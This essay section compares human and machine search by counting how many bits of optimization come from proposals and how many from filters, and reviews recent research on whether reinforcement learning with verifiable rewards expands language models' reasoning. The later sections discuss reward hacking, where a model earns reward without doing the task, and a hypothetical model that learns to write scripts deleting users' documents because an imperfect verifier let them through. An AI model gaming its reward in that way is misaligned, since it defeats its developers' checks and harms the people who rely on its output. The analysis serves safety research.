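Most of the ideas that a person considers and drops leave no record, unlike a language model's failed programs, which a developer can count. Theories about how people find plans therefore rely on notebooks and sketches, experiments with much simpler tasks, and people's impressions of their own thinking. In this section, a candidate is an idea or plan that someone considers, the target is the set of ideas that would actually work, and the verifier is usually the person's own judgment.

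In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that all creative thought depends on blind variation and selective retention, meaning that people produce ideas without knowing which will succeed, then keep the ones that work. *Without Miracles* (Cziko, 1995) quotes Campbell's reasoning that anyone who goes beyond existing knowledge has to do some "fumbling in the dark".

### What "blind" means

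A blind search doesn't have to be random, although random variants are always blind (Simonton, 2013, *Creative Thoughts as Acts of Free Will*). Campbell's example was a radar beam, which sweeps steadily through every direction whether or not there is an aircraft to find. The enumerator at the combination lock is blind in the same way.

Dean Keith Simonton is the theory's main advocate among psychologists. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022), he says that he was wrong to equate blindness with randomness in his earlier work. He now describes each idea with three numbers from 0 to 1: how likely the person was to think of it at the start, how useful it proves, and how well the person knew its usefulness beforehand. An idea is blind to the extent that this prior knowledge is low. He then defines

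creativity = (1 − initial probability) × usefulness × (1 − prior knowledge)

sightedness = initial probability × usefulness × prior knowledge

When a mathematician solves a quadratic equation with the standard formula, the idea's initial probability, usefulness and prior knowledge are all 1, so its sightedness is 1 and its creativity is 0. An idea with an initial probability of 0.1, a usefulness of 0.9 and prior knowledge of 0.5 has a creativity of about 0.41.

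These definitions make part of the theory true automatically, because an idea that someone already knew would work can't count as creative. Simonton concedes that the theory can look like a tautology, but he derives two predictions from it. Creative people should produce many ideas that fail, and the quality of their ideas should vary unpredictably instead of improving steadily, so they should sometimes return to an idea they had put aside.

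Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* show both patterns. The poet Elizabeth Bishop left more than a dozen heavily marked drafts of the 19-line poem "One Art". Coleridge claimed to have composed "Kubla Khan" whole in an opium dream, but surviving evidence contradicts him, which shows that creators' accounts can be unreliable. Simonton accepts that single cases can't confirm the theory. Confirming it would require a large, representative sample of well-documented work, and it would fail as a general theory of exceptional creativity if highly creative people usually got their best ideas on the first try.

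Even that test would not show how much guidance people have. Someone whose ideas each have a 10% chance of working will average nine failures before a success, in no particular order of quality. That person fits both predictions but needs only 3.3 bits of selection, while someone whose ideas work once in a million tries needs 20 bits.

### Are ideas guided from the start?

Critics say that people's ideas are guided by what they already know. For example, a chemist looking for a new catalyst doesn't consider every object in the laboratory. In *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, Kronfeldner (2010) develops this criticism and examines three attempts to reconcile guidance with blind variation. She thinks all three fail because one makes the theory trivial, another is conceptually confused and the third lacks evidence. She concludes that the two sides disagree about whether to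 interpret the facts in Darwinian terms, not about the facts.

Stein and Lipton offer one defence in *Where guesses come from*. They accept that rules of thumb direct much of people's guessing, but argue that many of these rules arose through blind variation and selection. This may be right, but it explains how people's proposals became good, not how many candidates they need today. AlphaZero's move probabilities also came from long trial and error, yet they let it ignore most moves.

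Simonton's better reply is that blindness comes in degrees. When James Watson worked out how the four bases of DNA pair up, he knew that one of four arrangements had to fit, so he had two bits of selection left to do. Chargaff's rules, which state which bases occur in equal amounts, would have guided him further, but he didn't use them. Once both sides accept that blindness varies, the useful question is how many bits a person's knowledge supplies and how many are left for trial and error.

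### Noise in repeated judgments

Psychologists can measure noise more directly by asking someone the same question twice. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews many such experiments. People choosing between two gambles of similar average value reversed their choice about 25% of the time when they saw the same pair again. Some reversals came from a gradual shift towards safer gambles, but more than 14% of repeated choices remained inconsistent after researchers accounted for that shift.

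A common model treats the mind as a deterministic calculator whose answers get blurred:

response = f(stimulus) + random error

Here f is a fixed rule, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The model doesn't explain choices well when one gamble is better however much a person likes risk. For example, a gamble with a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10 is better than one with a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. In two studies, people chose inconsistently between such pairs only 2% and 5% of the time. If noise affected only the final answer, people should be inconsistent here too whenever the options are close in value. A simpler explanation is that people's attitude to risk varies from moment to moment, which changes many choices but never makes the worse gamble look better.

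In another experiment, people combined a series of visual cues to decide which category the cues indicated. The way their errors grew with the number of cues suggested that noise entered at each step of the reasoning. The researchers also repeated identical trials, which let them separate consistent mistakes from variable ones. About two-thirds of the imperfection in people's reasoning was variable.

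In one timing experiment, a participant tried to press a key every three seconds, 1,000 times in a row. In experiments like this, changes from one interval to the next are heavy-tailed, meaning that most are small but a few are very large. Changes as rare as those three standard deviations from the average in a normal distribution are about five standard deviations away in the data. The errors are also correlated over long stretches, so someone who is pressing too slowly now is likely to be pressing too slowly many presses later.

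### Sampling or added noise?

Sanborn and colleagues propose that these patterns arise because the mind samples hypotheses locally, moving from one to a similar one. Someone looking at a blurry photo might first think of a cheetah and then consider a leopard. The mind follows a rule like the one QAlign uses for a language model's answers. It always switches if the new hypothesis is more probable, and sometimes switches if it is less probable. Over many steps, the share of time spent on each hypothesis approaches its probability, so the mind never has to calculate all the probabilities at once.

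A single chain of small steps rarely makes a large jump. The researchers therefore favour running several chains, most of which explore a flattened distribution and can swap places with the main one. The swaps produce occasional large jumps and long-lasting correlations.

| Measurement | Independent noise added to the answer | Local sampling with several chains | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on successive trials | unrelated | correlated over long stretches | correlated over long stretches |
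| Changes between estimates | normally distributed | some very large jumps | some very large jumps |
| Timing of large changes | no pattern | clustered together | clustered together |
| Spread of repeated probability estimates | about the same everywhere | widest near 50% | widest near 50% |

The last row follows from counting samples. If someone estimates the chance of rain by imagining ten independent days and counting the wet ones, their repeated estimates will have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points when the true chance is 50% and 9 points when it is 90%.

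These results rule out the simplest model of added noise, but a deterministic mind with more complicated noise, such as slow drifts in attention, could also produce correlated errors. The sampling model doesn't fit perfectly, since it may need a heavy-tailed target distribution to produce jumps as large as people's, but it fit most participants in a price prediction task better than models without sampling.

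Better tests would change how many samples a person can draw. With independent samples, four times as many should halve the spread of the answers. A person's first guess should also strongly influence quick answers, and its influence should fade with more time to think. Added noise predicts neither effect without further assumptions. Studies have found that people choose less predictably when distracted, as sampling predicts, but distraction could also cause more careless mistakes. The researchers hope that a model fitted to a person's behaviour in one task will predict what that person does in very different tasks. That would be harder to explain by adding a new source of noise for each task.

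None of these tests can show that the mind is truly random, because a deterministic process with a hidden state, like a pseudo-random number generator, could produce the same data.

The experiments also provide more evidence about generation than about selection. In the sampling model, the mind often averages or counts its samples, whereas someone looking for a plan has to choose one candidate and reject the others.

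### Babble and prune

In 2018, a blogger described everyday thinking as babble and prune. To continue a sentence, the mind babbles many possible words, using a weak, local filter that checks little more than grammar and rough relevance. A strong, global filter then prunes them based on whether the whole sentence reads well and whether the writer believes it. If the strong filter's standards are far above the quality of the babble, nothing gets through and the person has nothing to say. The blogger advised relaxing the filter for a while when this happens.

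A reader objected that there are far too many possible thoughts for random babble ever to reach one the strong filter would accept. In this reader's view, babble comes from matching patterns the person has already learned.

The arithmetic supports the objection. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are about 10^43 strings of ten words. If the weak filter leaves five plausible words at each position, about 10 million strings remain. If only one string is acceptable, finding it takes 143 bits of selection, of which the weak filter supplies 120. If the strong filter can also judge the sentence word by word, the writer has to try at most 50 words.

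### Planning a shopping trip in two ways

An AI researcher who writes as johnswentworth (2022) suggests in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* that people may plan through a series of thoughts that each rule out many plans at once, rather than by comparing whole plans. Someone planning a grocery trip might notice that there are a dozen stores around town but free time is scarce, so they check their calendar before choosing a store. Frozen food has to go straight home, so they look for a time at the end of the day.

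The essay describes one general method for this problem, which it calls relaxation. The planner ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the solution to guide the search for a full plan. In a maze, for instance, ignoring the walls makes the shortest path a straight line to the exit, so it makes sense to first try directions that lead closer to it.

Suppose the shopper has these options:

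| Choice | Options | Options that work |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 40 slots | 1 (three are free, but only one comes just before going home) |
| Store | 12 | 2 near where the shopper will be |
| Route | 5 | 3 fast enough |

Of the 2,400 complete plans, six work. A shopper who generates whole plans at random will consider 400 on average to find one that works. Most plans fail the first check, which is against the calendar, so the search takes about 440 checks in total.

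A shopper who works through the constraints checks 40 time slots to find the three that are free, then checks which of those comes before going home, and then checks up to 12 stores and up to five routes. This takes at most 60 checks, and the shopper considers only one complete plan, which is the one that works.

The order of the choices affects how long the search takes. Suppose the shopper picks a store first, looks through the calendar for a time slot that suits it, and starts again with another store if there isn't one. This search takes about 150 time-slot checks on average, because five stores in six are in the wrong place for the only good slot.

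Leon Lang, a commenter, objected that solving each subproblem still seems to involve babbling, since someone, or some computer program, has to go through the stores to find one that is open. johnswentworth replied that babbling is fine for small subproblems and that most of the work is in reducing a big problem to small ones. In the shopping example, adding a choice with ten options, only one of which works, raises the number of whole plans the shopper must try from 400 to 4,000 on average, but adds at most ten checks if the shopper solves each subproblem separately. This advantage shrinks when choices depend heavily on one another, because the shopper may have to go back and change an earlier one.

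Neither method protects against a constraint the shopper forgets. If the shopper forgets about the frozen food, all three free slots seem fine. Assuming each slot has two nearby stores and three fast routes, 18 plans pass the check, but only six get the food home frozen. If every slot is equally likely, the shopper has a two in three chance of choosing a plan that ruins the food with either method.

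The shopping account is probably closer to how people plan, since few people could consider hundreds of whole plans for an errand. But both it and babble and prune rest on introspection, and the two are compatible if people babble within subproblems. For example, a shopper might find a free time slot systematically and then consider whichever stores come to mind.

### Noisy, useful or necessary?

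The evidence that human judgment is noisy is strong, at least for simple tasks that researchers can repeat many times. We can reasonably expect noise in planning too, but these experiments don't measure how much of a plan comes from noise.

Some evidence suggests that noise is useful. In one set of learning tasks, noise in people's calculations helped them adapt when rewards changed unpredictably. Random steps can also move a search off a local peak. But noise is harmful when someone has to brake for traffic or place a foot on a stair.

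Some of the benefits that Sanborn and colleagues attribute to noise come from considering several possibilities, which doesn't require randomness. In their example, a driver approaches a flock of geese on the road. If there are 20 geese and an independent 10% chance of hitting each, the chance of hitting at least one is 88%. A driver who sampled possible collisions at random would learn to stop, but so would one who considered each goose in turn.

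Their strongest claim is that noise is essential to human intelligence. They argue that the brain can't calculate exact probabilities in a complicated world, so it has to approximate them, and that sampling is a good way to do so. But statisticians use some approximations that involve no sampling, and Yudkowsky's argument against randomness suggests that a well-chosen sequence of hypotheses could do as well as a random one. The sampling model's good fit is evidence that people use noise, but it doesn't show that they would think worse without it. Testing that would require reducing the noise in someone's reasoning without changing how many hypotheses they consider, and none of the experiments in the review does this.

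## Where the optimization power lies: in the proposals or in the filter

A shopper who works through the constraints tests far fewer plans than one who babbles whole plans, because the constraints rule out most plans before testing. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) ask where a search's bits of optimization come from. One of their answers is that a searcher can shrink the space first. Chess masters remember positions from real games better than novices do because they see familiar groups of pieces as single units. They lose this advantage when the positions are random. The masters' concepts leave out most arrangements that never occur in play, so good moves make up a larger share of what remains.

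A simple identity divides the bits between the two parts of a search. Let u be the chance that a uniformly random guess is on target, and p the chance that one of the generator's candidates is. Then

log₂(1/u) = log₂(p/u) + log₂(1/p)

If a blind guess hits the target with probability u and a generated candidate hits it with probability p, the proposals supply log₂(p/u) bits of the total and the filter supplies the other log₂(1/p), the selection bits. When u is 2^−60 and p is 2^−10, blind guessing takes about 10^18 tries on average and the generator takes 1,024, so the proposals supply 50 bits and the filter 10. For the pushbutton lock, p and u are both 1/160,000, so all 17.3 bits come from the filter. The proposals' share is negative if the generator is so biased toward wrong candidates that it hits the target less often than blind guessing would.

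### The ten cases compared

Few cases have a value for u, so most table entries give only the filter's share. The figures for plans and human thinking come from invented examples.

| Case | Source of variety | Filter | Rough division of bits | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | Random or systematic guesses | Exact check | Proposals 0, filter 17.3 | Repeating failed guesses |
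| Go and chess | Legal moves, weighted by learned priors | Tree search with learned values | At most 8.5 in total for one Go move, split unknown | Misjudging a whole type of position |
| Formal proofs | Sampled proof steps | Proof checker | No figures | Proving the wrong statement |
| Repeated sampling | Temperature | Answer key or tests | Filter 2.7 to 12.3 | Samples that share one wrong idea |
| AlphaCode | Temperature, random tags, two languages | Tests and clustering | Filter up to 19.9 | Correct programs ranked below tenth |
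| Incomplete unit tests | Temperature | Tests with gaps | Hard problems need 2.9 from the filter, tests apply 1.5 | Hidden bugs |
| Best-of-n | Temperature | Learned reward model | Filter up to 15.9 | Overrated answers |
| Evolutionary search | Rewrites of earlier programs | Automatic evaluator | Filter up to about 25 | Exploiting the evaluator |
| Plans | Base distribution of plans | Imperfect judgment | Filter 10 for a good plan, 20 for an opposed one | Accepting an opposed plan |
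| Human thinking | Associations and noise | The person's own judgment | Proposals 120, filter 23 for a ten-word sentence | Forgetting a constraint |

The range for repeated sampling comes from average solve rates of 15.9% and 0.02%, but hard problems depend on the filter far more than the average suggests. The best-of-n figure assumes 60,000 samples. The figure for evolutionary search assumes that each of FunSearch's 140 runs drew a million samples, and four of those runs found the record cap set. This figure is only an upper limit, because earlier winners also improved the later proposals.

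None of the filters in the table supplies more than about 25 bits, because each extra bit doubles the number of candidates needed. Even with a billion candidates, a filter can supply only about 30 bits. A 500-character program written with 100 possible symbols is one of about 2^3,322 strings. If 2^1,000 of those strings worked, a filter on uniformly random strings would still have to supply about 2,322 bits to find one. So for any long output, nearly all the bits must come from the proposals.

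The filter still matters. A generator that is right once in 1,000 tries may have supplied thousands of bits of optimization, but its user can't rely on a single unfiltered answer.

### What the division leaves out

The proposals' share depends on what counts as a blind guess. Specifying Ashby's 13-symbol equation takes 73 bits if each symbol could be any of 50 signs, and 56 bits if there are only 20 signs. If a generator writes the equation once in 1,024 tries, the same generator therefore contributes 63 bits in the first case and 46 in the second. The filter contributes 10 bits in both. The difference between two generators with the same target, log₂(p₂/p₁), also stays the same, because the probability of a blind guess succeeding, u, cancels out. AlphaCode 2's advantage of about 13 bits over AlphaCode is therefore more reliable than any total for either system.

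The bits also don't reflect how bad a miss is, because *Measuring Optimization Power* uses only the ranking of outcomes. If every harmless miss in the disk-cleaning example became a script that deletes the owner's documents, p would stay at 1% and the division would not change. The choice of ranking also matters. The destructive script gets 13.3 bits when outcomes are ranked by the space freed, because it is the best in 10,000, but none when they are ranked by what the owner wants, because it comes last.

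### Selection and control

Counting bits is harder for a system that gets only one run, such as a heat-seeking missile. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski calls this kind of optimization control, as opposed to selection among many candidates. To measure how small a target the missile hit, someone has to assume what an unguided missile would have done, and assuming random steering gives a different answer from assuming a straight line. The missile may also contain no explicit goal, in which case an observer has to infer one.

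Selection turns into control as checking candidates takes more resources. If the search can't check even one candidate, it has to return the first, and the proposals must supply every bit of optimization. Demski counts a gambler's choice among slot machines as control because each bad choice loses real money, even though the gambler can play any machine. Being able to try any option at any time therefore isn't enough to make a problem one of selection.

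Selection and control are often nested. A chess program uses selection to choose each irreversible move, while training is a selection process that produces controllers. Choosing which candidate to test next is also a small control problem, because the search can't recover the computation used on a poor one. Demski admits to some remaining confusion, and suggests that the distinction may be better at separating ways of analysing a system than kinds of system.

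For planning, the practical difference is where plans are tested. A search that tests plans in a model can discard the bad ones, but the model's errors carry over to the plan it keeps.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Bits like the 50 in the first example usually come from earlier selection. AlphaGo Zero's priors, for instance, came from many earlier searches. In the terms of Beren Millidge's essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, search on the current problem is direct optimization, and the trained network's reuse of past work is amortized optimization.

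With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find whatever scores highest, while an amortized one would match the solutions in its training data as exactly as possible. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100. The training data contains no such book, so a more accurate model would only get better at imitating how people today imagine one.

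Millidge concludes that amortized systems are probably safer. More compute can make a direct optimizer behave in ways it never has before, while an amortized system should stay close to its training data and fail mainly by generalizing badly. This argument is reasonable if the data is safe, but weaker if the data consists of outputs that passed an imperfect filter. The distinction is also less clear in current language models, since Millidge counts step-by-step reasoning as a basic form of direct optimization.

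### How training moves bits into the proposals

The simplest way to move optimization power from the filter into the proposals is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. A model writes many answers, a verifier discards those that fail, and the developer trains the model on the rest. If the model learned to reproduce the accepted answers exactly, its new success rate would be the precision of the old search, which is the fraction of accepted answers that were actually correct.

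Suppose p, the chance that a sampled answer is correct, is 1%, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 0.1% of wrong ones. Training on the accepted answers would raise p to 91%. The filter's share of the optimization would fall from 6.6 bits to 0.1, and a single sample would be correct as often as the result of the whole search was before training.

Training on the accepted answers also moves the verifier's errors into the model. Wrong answers that pass the check made up 0.1% of the model's output before training and make up 9% afterwards. Filtering again with the same verifier would remove none of them, because the verifier accepts everything the model now writes. In the disk-cleaning example, the destructive script would go from one sample in 10,000 to about one in 100. Picking the best of ten scripts would then return it 9.5% of the time, up from 0.1%. Real training never copies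 the accepted answers this exactly, but it shifts the model's output in the same direction.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works more gradually. In GRPO, a widely used version, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the verifier gives 1 to those with the right final answer and 0 to the others. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem.

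### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them as the number of samples grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 samples. In one training run, single-sample accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 samples fell.

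The base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write, without giving it new ones. Training a small model on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised coverage at every number of samples.

One reply is that coverage counts lucky answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a correct answer only if a judge model also approved the reasoning. The trained model then stayed ahead of the base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests at every sample count up to 1,024. But lucky answers can't fully explain the crossover. The trained model's advantage was much less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on a third. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover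 in programming, where guessing a program that passes all the tests is nearly impossible. They also read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it solved, and found at least one sound solution for five of the six they could judge.

A different reply accepts the fall in coverage but blames the way developers train. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, start from the slope of the coverage formula:

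gain in coverage per unit of p = k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, its coverage at 256 samples is almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't raise coverage, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often. Most RLVR updates have this effect. Chen and colleagues therefore weighted each problem by how much coverage it could still gain. The table compares this method with ordinary GRPO for a 7-billion-parameter model.

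| Training | MATH-500, 1 sample | MATH-500, 256 samples | AIME 2025, 1 sample | AIME 2025, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Weighted by possible gain | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the figures in the last column correspond to 16, 14 and 19 problems solved. Chen and colleagues found that after ordinary training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but failed a larger number that the base model had solved. The base model may have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems with more attempts, since a problem that it solves once in 1,000 tries has a 77% chance of remaining unsolved after 256.

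In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) located the loss more precisely using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution, so they could measure what share of them the model found. After step 50 of one training run, the share found in 320 samples fell from 34% to 11%. The model had mostly stopped proposing certain opening moves, but it could still complete solutions that began with them. When Zhou and Li supplied a neglected first number and operation, the model completed such a solution 21% of the time, compared with 2% without the hint.

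The strongest evidence that RLVR can go further comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao et al., 2025). Sun and colleagues gave a model puzzles in a programming language invented for the experiment. It solved none of 100 test problems in 128 tries each, and ordinary pass/fail training didn't help. They then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and returned to pass/fail rewards once the model was making some progress. The model still solved under 1% of the problems for about 450 steps, but then its success rate rose sharply and ended at 100%. Partial credit lets the search find the bits it needs a few at a time instead of all at once.

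Counting bits resolves some of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomical number of samples, even random tokens would include a correct solution, so whether a solution is "in" the base model is a matter of degree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a model got right only after training. The base model solved them 23.5% of the time with one sample and solved all of them within 64, so training could raise their success rate by only about two bits. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, 12,800 failures in a row suggest an average success rate below about one in 4,300, so training raised it by at least 12 bits. It is fair to call the first result sharpening and the second discovery, but there is no clear cutoff between them.

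Whether reinforcement learning raises coverage seems to depend on how hard the training problems are for the model. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on arithmetic problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning never raised coverage at 128 samples on problems of that length. It raised coverage on longer problems when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally.

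Recombining known steps also appears easier than inventing a method. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), reinforcement learning helped most on combinations of steps that the model had not seen, but in *OMEGA* (2025) accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that a model that had already learned to reason both forwards and backwards improved because it learned during training which direction to use, while models that had learned only one direction levelled off.

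All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't support extending my reading to the largest models.

### The verifier's errors in a trained model

RLVR rewards whatever the verifier checks, so when the verifier checks only the final answer, a flawed solution with the right answer earns the same reward as a sound one. Wen and colleagues prove that RLVR still favours sound reasoning on average, provided that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Late in their training run, the model got nearly all the easy training questions right, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on faulty reasoning.

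Formatting is a less harmful example. In Zhou and Li's main experiment, fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs were in the required format, so part of its early improvement came from learning that format. Rewarding correct intermediate steps can help with flawed reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that such rewards reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task properly. The researchers could check every step exactly because a program had generated the problems.

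### Precision and target-opposed outputs

If a fraction p of proposals are on target, and the filter accepts on-target candidates at rate t and others at rate f, then the odds that an accepted candidate is on target are p/(1 − p) × t/f. The first factor depends on the proposals and the second on the filter. An exact filter guarantees precision whatever the proposals are, but with an imperfect one both factors matter. If p is 2^−10, reaching 99% precision takes a filter that accepts on-target candidates at about 100,000 times the rate it accepts others. If p is one half, a ratio of 99 is enough. However, f can rise as the generator improves, as it did with HumanEval's tests.

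For target-opposed outputs, the generator determines how often they arise (h) and the filter determines what share of them pass (g). Among the accepted candidates, the ratio is then

opposed : good = hg : tp

In the disk-cleaning example, the ratio of destructive to good scripts is 1 to 100. A verifier that caught nine out of ten destructive scripts would improve it to 1 to 1,000. A generator that wrote good scripts ten times as often would do the same, but only if it didn't also write destructive ones more often. Selecting the top-scoring output can make the ratio much worse, by up to a factor of n, when opposed outputs score highest.

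The cases differ mainly in g, which is zero for the lock. A proof checker stops invalid proofs but not valid proofs of the wrong statement. For plans that change the world, no exact check exists and g could be close to 1, so safety depends mostly on h being small. Training on accepted outputs can remove that protection by multiplying h by up to g/s, where s is the share of all candidates that pass. A stricter check makes this worse if it rejects good candidates but still accepts opposed ones. If the disk-cleaning verifier rejected nine in ten good scripts but none of the destructive ones, a model that learned to reproduce the accepted scripts would delete someone's documents 9% of the time instead of 1%.
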